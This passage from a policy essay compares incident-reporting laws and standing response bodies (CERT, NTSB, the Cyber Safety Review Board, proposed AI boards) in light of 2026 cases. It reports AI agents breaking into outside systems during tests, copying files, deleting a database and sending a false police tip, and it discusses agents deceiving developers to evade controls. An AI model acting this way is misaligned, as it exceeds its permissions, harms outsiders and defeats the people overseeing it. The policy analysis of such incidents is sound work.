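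The code of practice seems to cover the event either way, since it requires signatories to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack, within five days and doesn't mention injury. But the code says that the Act's definitions override its own. A developer reluctant to report a breach could therefore argue that it is reportable only if it also causes one of the harms on the Act's list.

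OpenAI sent no formal report on an incident known as "RubyGems", a Commission spokesperson confirmed, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026). The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI. Euractiv presents this as a failure to follow the rules, but also notes that the EU AI Act isn't entirely clear about how severe an incident must be before it has to be reported. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the Hugging Face intrusion was reportable under the Act, but that future incidents may not be.

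California's law misses the event because of its threshold. An analysis by the California Legislature puts a catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. New York uses the same definition of catastrophic risk. An online encyclopedia entry, *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, lists four kinds of incident that developers must report there:

- Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury.
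- A catastrophic risk materialises.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside an evaluation and in a way that increases catastrophic risk.

An incident that injures no one can still count as a catastrophic risk materialising if it causes $1 billion in damage, but copying 600 files would hardly do that. Deception can also be reportable without an injury. If the agent had hidden the stolen files from its monitors, the developer would have to consider reporting that as deception, but the exception for evaluations might still exclude the event because it happened in a test. That exception makes sense for a test that tries to provoke deception, since a positive result is then a finding rather than an emergency, but it makes less sense once the agent has left the test and entered a real website.

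None of the 2026 break-ins by OpenAI's, Anthropic's or Google's agents is known to have injured anyone or caused $1 billion in damage. A law like California's would therefore have required developers to report few of them, if any, and probably not even the Hugging Face intrusion. California does require large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, according to the bill text published by the law firm Sidley. Developers might describe the general danger of such tests in those summaries without disclosing that one had gone wrong.

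The federal rules for cyber incidents fit the event best. The definition that National Law Review quotes includes jeopardising the confidentiality of information "without lawful authority". Copying the files does that, whether the intruder is a person or an agent. If the website belongs to a federal civilian agency, the agency must report the incident under existing requirements. Another owner might have to report it under CIRCIA if the owner belongs to one of the 16 covered sectors and the loss is "substantial". But this duty falls on the party least likely to know about the incident, since few of the outsiders that agents reached in 2026 noticed anything.

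The developer knows that the owner's files are gone, but the reporting duties in the table only require it to notify governments. It could meet every deadline without telling the owner, who might then learn of the loss from the news.

The deadlines also don't speed up detection. In the example, the code's five days start when the developer learns that its model was involved, so a report made 19 days after the event can still be on time. Anthropic took 72 days to discover its agent's false tip to the Philadelphia police, and a deadline that starts at discovery would not have shortened that delay. Elsewhere, the code addresses slow detection by calling for signatories to look for incidents in police and media reports, social media and incident databases, and to tell outsiders how to report them.

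### What happens to a report

The EU's regulator had been hearing about incidents informally before its new powers began. On 31 July, officials said OpenAI and Anthropic had both told the Commission about their agents' break-ins before the news became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Informal notice can be fast, and nobody has to decide first whether an incident is "serious", but outsiders can't tell what the companies said or left out.

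Since 2 August the AI Office has been able to demand answers from providers of general-purpose models. It first used this power on 29 August, when it sent formal requests about safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of released models (Mondaq, *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, 2026). The Commission has not named the recipients. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

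The Office has also opened several channels for complaints, but an organisation that finds an agent in its systems may not qualify to use any of them. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) explains that the general complaints tool excludes violations of the duties on general-purpose models. A second channel covers those violations, but only companies that build products on the model can use it. A third lets whistleblowers with a professional connection to the provider report anonymously. The owner of the government website has no such connection. It could still write to the AI Office, but without the standing that a formal channel gives.

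In California, the public will see little of what developers report. According to CalMatters (2025), nobody can obtain the incident reports through a public records request. The state will share them with legislators and the governor, possibly after removing what companies call trade secrets. The Office of Emergency Services must also publish an annual report on the incidents it has reviewed, and State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* sets 1 January 2027 as the date for the first. That report may cover few incidents because the reporting threshold is so high.

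LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* adds that the consequences of a report are unclear. It also points out that the law doesn't protect outside evaluators from retaliation for reporting. An evaluator that reports a client to the state risks losing the client. The lack of protection could matter a good deal, because companies such as Irregular run tests for several developers and may be the first to see that the same fault affects all of them.

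### Channels between governments, and inquiries

In 2026 the US government also opened channels that don't depend on a statutory duty, including one with China for AI incidents. In the Forum's terms, this channel is a means of sharing information, and each government can share only what it already knows. If an American developer's agent entered a Chinese hospital's network without hurting anyone, neither California's law nor New York's would require the developer to tell an American official, so the US government might have nothing to share.

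The White House accord is a voluntary agreement with technology companies on internal controls and outside auditors. An auditor might find an incident that a company had missed or kept quiet, but the accord gives affected parties no terms they can enforce. The federal Super Intelligence Force publicly criticised what Anthropic's agents had done on government websites, but Anthropic had already investigated the incident, so the criticism came too late to help contain it.

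Legislators set up each official inquiry ad hoc after an incident has attracted attention, so a less visible incident may never lead to one. In Australia, where OpenAI took 84 days to warn the agency behind the Medicare portal, Parliament has opened an inquiry. In the United States, senators took evidence on the Hugging Face intrusion in September, two months after it ended. An inquiry can't revoke a stolen password, and it relies on records that others chose to keep. But it can compare several companies' conduct and examine why nobody stopped a test, which a short form filed within 72 hours cannot do.

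### Should reporting be compulsory?

Developers that report incidents voluntarily can lose customers to those that don't. If five companies each have ten incidents a year and only two disclose them, the public sees 20 incidents, all at those two companies. A legal duty to report removes this disadvantage if every company obeys it. It also lets one authority see incidents across companies. In the summer of 2026, a regulator that received reports from two of Irregular's clients could have asked the other clients whether their tests had the same open connection.

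The Frontier Model Forum told NIST's workshop that deadlines should leave time for thorough analysis. The Forum represents companies that would have to meet the deadlines, but Anthropic's experience supports its argument. Six days after identifying the three break-ins by its agents, Anthropic published an explanation of its models' behaviour, but withdrew it in September. A strict deadline for explanations would produce more mistakes of this kind. The argument is weaker against a deadline for facts, since Anthropic already knew which systems its agents had entered. The EU's code sensibly calls for the facts first and the causes later.

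The Forum also warned against rules under which sharing information accidentally triggers a duty to report. If a developer might face a legal deadline because it described a near-miss to competitors, its lawyers will advise it to say less. Legislators could avoid this by stating that such exchanges don't count as reports or admissions.

The number of reports is another concern, and a serious one for CISA. Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026) cites the agency's estimate that its proposed rule would cover about 316,000 organisations. If each sent one report a year, CISA would receive about 870 a day. According to MeriTalk, many commenters asked the agency to reduce the burden, define its terms more clearly and align the rule with other federal requirements. Volume would be much less of a problem if the duty applied only to developers of advanced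 models, because there are far fewer of them. It is a good reason to exempt small operators like the seed shop's owner, since a federal agency would learn very little from a report about the shop's 38 deleted orders.

The most difficult problem is that a duty to report incidents can discourage companies from looking for them. Anthropic chose to search about 481 million transcripts for its own failures. If each discovery had brought a risk of a fine, a less scrupulous company might have searched fewer. Since the reporting deadline usually runs from when a company becomes aware of an incident, a company that never looks may never have to report. A reporting law therefore also needs to require companies to search, and to penalize concealment more heavily than the incident itself.

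Voluntary reporting suits near-misses better than mandatory reporting does, because near-misses are numerous, hard to define and embarrassing. An inspector would struggle to show, for example, that a company had failed to report a command that its database blocked. NIST and the NSA already invite such reports voluntarily, and companies will probably send more of them if the agencies keep the details confidential and send back useful warnings.

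The case for mandatory reporting is strongest when an agent enters an outsider's system without permission. The outsider has a direct interest in knowing, often can't find out alone, and didn't agree to take part in the test. Legislators could require a brief notice to the outsider and to one authority within a few days, whether or not anybody was hurt. The notice would give the dates, the accounts the agent used and the data it took. In the February example, the website's owner would learn, while its own access logs still existed, which 600 files the agent had taken.

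## Whether standing response bodies work better than improvisation

A notice that an agent has taken 600 files helps the owner only if somebody knows what to do next. An organisation can decide this in advance by setting roles, triggers, evidence rules and reporting routes (an institutionalised response), or it can improvise once the incident has begun. Governments must similarly decide whether to set up permanent bodies to coordinate responses or investigate causes. The case for a company plan differs from the case for a public body because a shutdown has to happen within minutes, while an investigation may take a year.

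### Five premises

The argument for institutionalised response rests on five claims about incidents caused by agents:

- Agents act faster than organisations can agree on who does what.
- The party at fault holds the evidence.
- The harm crosses from one organisation to another.
- The same causes recur at different developers.
- Disclosure is costly to whoever discloses.

If all these claims hold, an improvised response will start late and rely on evidence that an interested party has selected. It will also miss some victims and leave other developers to repeat the fault. The 2026 cases support some of these claims much better than others.

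The speed of an incident mattered less than the far longer delays when developers failed to recognise it or act on it. Anthropic, for example, took 72 days to notice its agent's false police tip. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* does cite a Bloomberg report that the intrusion took hours, where a skilled human would have needed weeks. Such speed is a good reason for automatic shutdown and for deciding in advance who may order one, but not for a federal board, which could hardly convene in a few hours.

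The claim about evidence has the strongest support. Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI, quoted in Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, wrote that as far as they knew, the only people to examine OpenAI's incident did so "at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent". Hugging Face could reconstruct what the agents did on its servers, but OpenAI held the records of the agents' reasoning. The claim is weaker for failures in ordinary use. PocketOS operated the agent that deleted its database, so the main victim already had some of the evidence and good reason to examine it.

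In nearly all the break-ins during tests, harm spread from one organisation to another, which affects what operators will pay for. Suppose a response plan costs $50,000 a year and would reduce the damage from a serious incident by $1 million. The plan is worth having if the chance of such an incident exceeds 5% a year. But if outsiders suffer 80% of the damage, the operator saves only $200,000, so the plan pays for itself only if the chance exceeds 25%. If the chance is between 5% and 25%, the plan would save more than it costs overall, but an operator that considers only its own costs would not buy it.

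The same causes recurred across developers, although one supplier's faulty setup accounts for much of this. Improvised sharing worked quite well in that case, but it depended on the companies choosing to share.

The cost of disclosure is the least certain of the five. Anthropic's thorough search made its record look worse than Google's, but that doesn't show that it lost any customers. Lawsuits are a more definite risk. In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, the policy analyst Adam Thierer warned that incident reporting could lead to lawsuits. Jeanmarie, of the non-profit Future Society, replied that a well-designed system reduces the risk, because a company in court has to show that it acted reasonably. A report can give a plaintiff useful facts and the company proof of diligence. Which effect is larger depends partly on whether the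 law allows plaintiffs to use the report.

### CERT and the Morris worm

The first standing body for internet emergencies followed a fairly successful improvisation. On 2 November 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a self-copying program that disrupted an estimated 6,000 computers, about a tenth of the internet. Researchers at Berkeley, MIT and elsewhere analyzed the program and circulated fixes within a couple of days. They had trouble reaching many sites, which had disconnected to protect themselves and could no longer receive the emails explaining the fixes. On the first night, a friend of Morris's posted instructions for stopping the program, but network delays kept them from arriving in time to help.

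Within weeks, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University. The centre ran a hotline, kept a list of technical contacts and had no power to punish anyone. A victim could call without knowing who was responsible, and the centre would look for the right person. Hugging Face and OpenAI had no such intermediary in July 2026.

CERT also pressured software makers without regulating them. Under a policy it adopted in 2000, it normally published a flaw 45 days after receiving the report, whether or not the maker had a fix. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, estimated that disclosure made a maker nearly two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment. Makers also responded more slowly to flaws that CERT had not disclosed.

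This is unusually good evidence that a standing body changed behaviour, but it is about fixes rather than prevented intrusions. CERT may also have chosen flaws that makers would have taken seriously anyway. The number of incidents reported to CERT is even weaker evidence of its effect. It rose from six in 1988 to 137,529 in 2003, mostly because the internet and the number of attacks grew.

A similar centre for agents could quickly connect victims with operators and warn other developers about a flaw in shared software. It would have more difficulty with faults in a model, because a software fix usually works for everyone who installs it, but a developer who retrains a model to respect its limits can't be sure that the tendency to ignore them is gone.

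### Near-misses and crashes in aviation

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Its crew had misunderstood an ambiguous approach clearance. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. They reported it to United, which warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA.

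The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting programme the next year. Pilots hesitated to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the space agency NASA began to collect the reports instead. NASA removes names and other identifying details before it shares the lessons. The FAA generally may not use the reports to punish anyone, and a pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes. People have sent NASA well over a million reports, which suggests that they trust it.

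The October practices invite near-miss reports to NIST and the NSA. NIST, like NASA, does not regulate the people it wants reports from, but its invitation offers no legal immunity comparable to what people who report to NASA receive. A developer's lawyers may therefore advise it to report very little.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and can compel evidence, and aircraft operators must preserve wreckage and records. Airlines and manufacturers contribute their engineers' knowledge, but the board alone determines the probable cause. Federal law keeps the board's reports out of lawsuits for damages, so a company can help investigators understand its product without giving plaintiffs a report to use against it in court.

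Flying has become much safer since the 1970s, but better engines, flight simulators and warning devices also contributed, so it is hard to say how much credit the investigators deserve. The collision of an airliner and an army helicopter near Washington in January 2025, which killed 67 people, shows both their influence and its limits. The NTSB issued urgent recommendations that March, and the Transportation Secretary acted on them immediately. But the board had also been recommending since 2008 that all aircraft carry receivers that show pilots the traffic around them, and a Senate bill to require them came one vote short of passing the House, according to WTOP News' *NTSB chair slams House aviation bill as ‘watered-down’ after 67 deaths* (2026). Ryan (2026) reports in *NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety Bill* that the board was still asking lawmakers in July to reconcile the House and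 Senate bills.

Independence doesn't guarantee resources either. The NTSB's staff fell from 445 to 416, which its *FY2027 Budget Submission* attributes to departures and a federal hiring freeze.

Two differences would make the NTSB model harder to apply to AI agents. Outsiders can see that an airliner has crashed, but a developer may be the only party that could notice what its agent did, so an AI investigator would learn of many cases only if developers had to report them. The NTSB can also send most of its aviation recommendations to one regulator, which has to consider them, whereas no American agency has comparable authority over AI developers.

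### The rise and fall of the Cyber Safety Review Board

The United States has tried to apply the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) model to computer security. The Belfer Center's *Learning from Cyber Incidents* describes a 2021 workshop at Harvard where over 70 experts discussed how incidents come to light, how to investigate them and how to share the results. President Biden ordered the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board in May 2021, and it began work in 2022.

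All 15 members of the Cyber Safety Review Board had other jobs, in government or at private companies. Tarah Wheeler, who runs a security company, told senators in January 2024 that an NTSB built the same way would have the head of the FAA, Boeing's chief pilot and Delta's chief revenue officer investigate crashes (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, *The Cyber Safety Review Board*, 2024). Robert Silvers, the board's chair, told Lawfare that private-sector members served in a personal capacity and could not share what they learned with their employers. That rule guards against leaks, but a member may still be reluctant to criticise a customer or too eager to criticise a competitor.

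The board had no power to compel evidence. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Cyber Safety Review Board Should Investigate Major Historical Incidents* explains that companies commonly start shielding themselves with attorney-client privilege as soon as they discover an incident. Telling the board what happened could weaken that protection in court. Non-disclosure agreements also limited what the board could quote or attribute.

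Subpoena power would have helped, but even Wheeler opposed giving it to a board with industry members, because their companies could then compel evidence from rivals. She wanted Congress to first establish an independent agency with full-time investigators. John Miller, who represented 80 technology companies, said subpoenas would damage CISA's cooperative relationship with industry.

The board's choice of cases also drew criticism. Biden had told it to start with SolarWinds, an espionage campaign that reached many federal agencies, but according to ProPublica it never did, for reasons that remain unclear. It first studied a flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of software, and then Lapsus$, a hacking group. Miller said the second report seemed to repeat many recommendations others had made.

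The third review was more successful. The board examined how Chinese hackers had entered senior officials' email through Microsoft's systems, and concluded in 2024 that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. The board had no subpoena power, but Microsoft cooperated. Such a board can therefore produce a critical report about a powerful company if the company chooses to help.

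In January 2025, the acting Secretary of Homeland Security ended all memberships of the department's advisory committees, including the Cyber Safety Review Board. Cybersecurity Dive reports that he cited the misuse of resources and a focus on national security. He could remove the board's members by memo because Congress had never established the board in law. The board was then investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese-backed group that had hacked nine American telecommunications companies. Four Democratic senators later asked for the board's return, according to ExecutiveGov's *Senators Call for Reestablishment of Cyber Attack Investigation Group*.

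### Proposals for AI emergencies

RAND, a policy research organisation, considered more extreme emergencies a year before the Hugging Face intrusion, in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025). The report defines loss of control as human oversight failing to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. It found no consensus on the warning signs and no clear threshold for triggering an emergency response.

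Somani and colleagues' proposals cover three stages. For detection, governments and developers would agree on a definition and criteria, improve their tests and track computing resources. For escalation, developers would write protocols and rehearse them, while governments would consider mandatory reporting and protect whistleblowers. For containment, developers would prepare fast, flexible measures. They warn that firewalls and malware detection may not be enough, and that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anybody notices.

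The missing threshold mattered on 27 June 2026, when OpenAI's on-call staff knew what the agents were doing but advised letting the test continue. This supports the RAND diagnosis more than its remedies, which nobody had tried. The definition is also so demanding that responders who waited for signs of a potential catastrophe would probably have let the June activity continue too.

After the intrusion, Public Citizen's *Congress Must Investigate the OpenAI–Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) called for an immediate congressional inquiry. Arnold and Llerena wanted a permanent investigative board modeled on the NTSB, able to compel documents and testimony and to work with outside experts such as METR. It would open a case only on a clear trigger and investigate only that incident. Lawmakers have since introduced two bills to create such a board.

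Senator Ed Markey's bill, introduced in September, would create an independent five-member board. The president would appoint the members and the Senate would confirm them, according to SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks*. ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe* reports that the board could issue subpoenas, would have to publish its findings and would run a voluntary, anonymised system for reporting near-misses. These provisions would address most of the old board's weaknesses.

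The ROOT CAUSE Act, which Representatives Morgan Luttrell and Ritchie Torres introduced on 18 November, would create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside CISA. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents* says that the board would have no enforcement authority, would not assign liability and would need a majority vote to open a review. According to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*, it would also have to publish its criteria for choosing cases. That might prevent another unexplained omission like that of SolarWinds. But CISA belongs to the department that dismissed the old board's members. A statute would make the new board harder to abolish, but might not stop the department from leaving it short of staff.

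Both bills will lapse unless they pass before the new Congress begins in January. Markey's party will then control both chambers, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that some incoming committee leaders are already resisting a special AI panel because they want to protect their own jurisdictions.

### The case for improvising

Someone could accept all five premises and still prefer to improvise, because rules written early may preserve a mistaken idea of the problem. Two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of powerful AI systems. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers only incidents outside "red-teaming or other structured testing",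 and only systems that a company offers to others. The bill would probably not have applied to the breach that prompted it, even if it had already been law, because the breach began inside a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released.

New bodies may also duplicate old ones. Senator Maggie Hassan counted at least 14 government entities that already reviewed cyber incidents in 2024. Responders who must brief several sets of officials have less time to contain the agents. An article from the security company Bitdefender blames the July breach on OpenAI's failure to isolate its test, and argues that stories about an AI "going rogue" miss this point. If so, better isolation and ordinary security work would do more good than another agency.

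Fixed requirements burden small companies most. Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes 168 hours a week, which requires at least four full-time employees, or about five allowing for holidays and illness. Five people make up 0.25% of the staff at a company with 2,000 employees, but 25% at a company with 20. A strict rule could therefore leave the market to the large developers, whose agents caused most of the known break-ins.

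A plan can also give false assurance. OpenAI had one and still restarted its tests four days before the intrusion. Executives without a plan might have been more nervous and waited.

Some of the best responses were improvised. The researchers who analysed the Morris worm had no response centre to direct them. Hugging Face's staff also had to improvise when commercial AI models refused to analyse the attack, and a procedure written in June might have relied on one of those models.

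### Plans that leave room for improvisation

These objections count heavily against detailed scripts, but less against deciding a few things in advance. The AI Kill Switch Act shows the danger of defining an incident too narrowly. An operator can instead decide beforehand who may stop an agent, which records to save and whom to call, and diagnose the problem when it happens. It can also plan responses short of a full shutdown. An article in Tech Policy Press (2024) describes a framework from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy with steps such as blocking certain users, slowing access or disabling one capability. The article focuses on misuse of released models and notes that developers lose most of these options once a model's weights are public.

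There is good reason to keep a new board out of the first hours of a response, when existing security teams know what to do and the board would duplicate their work. The board could add more later by obtaining training records and model reasoning that the company would prefer not to share. Arnold and Llerena suggest limiting investigations to one agency, with priority over others. Small companies could share a duty desk, much as organisations without their own experts could call CERT. Lawmakers could base requirements on what an agent can access.

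The concern about false assurance is harder to answer. In Scientific American, an expert named Saxe says better planning could have limited the Hugging Face breach, but admits he doesn't know the details of OpenAI's set-up. A longer plan at OpenAI might have covered cooperating agents but missed something else. Surprise drills would expose some gaps, as long as their designers don't simply rehearse the last incident.

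Research on disasters suggests that preparation and improvisation often support each other. In *Elements of Resilience After the World Trade Center Disaster*, Kendra and Wachtendorf (2003) studied New York's emergency operations centre, whose building collapsed on 11 September 2001. Within days, officials had set up a new centre on a Hudson River pier, where the city had been about to hold a bioterrorism exercise. No plan covered this, but the officials already knew one another and their roles, and some of the preparations for the exercise proved useful.

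*The Incident Command System* (Bigley and Roberts, 2001) found something similar in a Californian fire department. The department's fixed structure made clear who was in charge, and officers at a fire could depart from standard procedures within limits. Hugging Face's response fits this pattern, since its staff improvised their analysis after existing monitoring detected the intruders.

Both studies describe organisations that coped well, and neither compares them with similar organisations that had no plan. The 2026 incidents don't allow that comparison either, because the companies differed in their agents, their luck and what they chose to disclose. A developer could learn more by giving the same surprise drill to several teams, some with written triggers and some without, and timing how long each takes to stop the agents. The drill should include some false alarms, because otherwise a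 team that stops the agents at every alert would get the best score.
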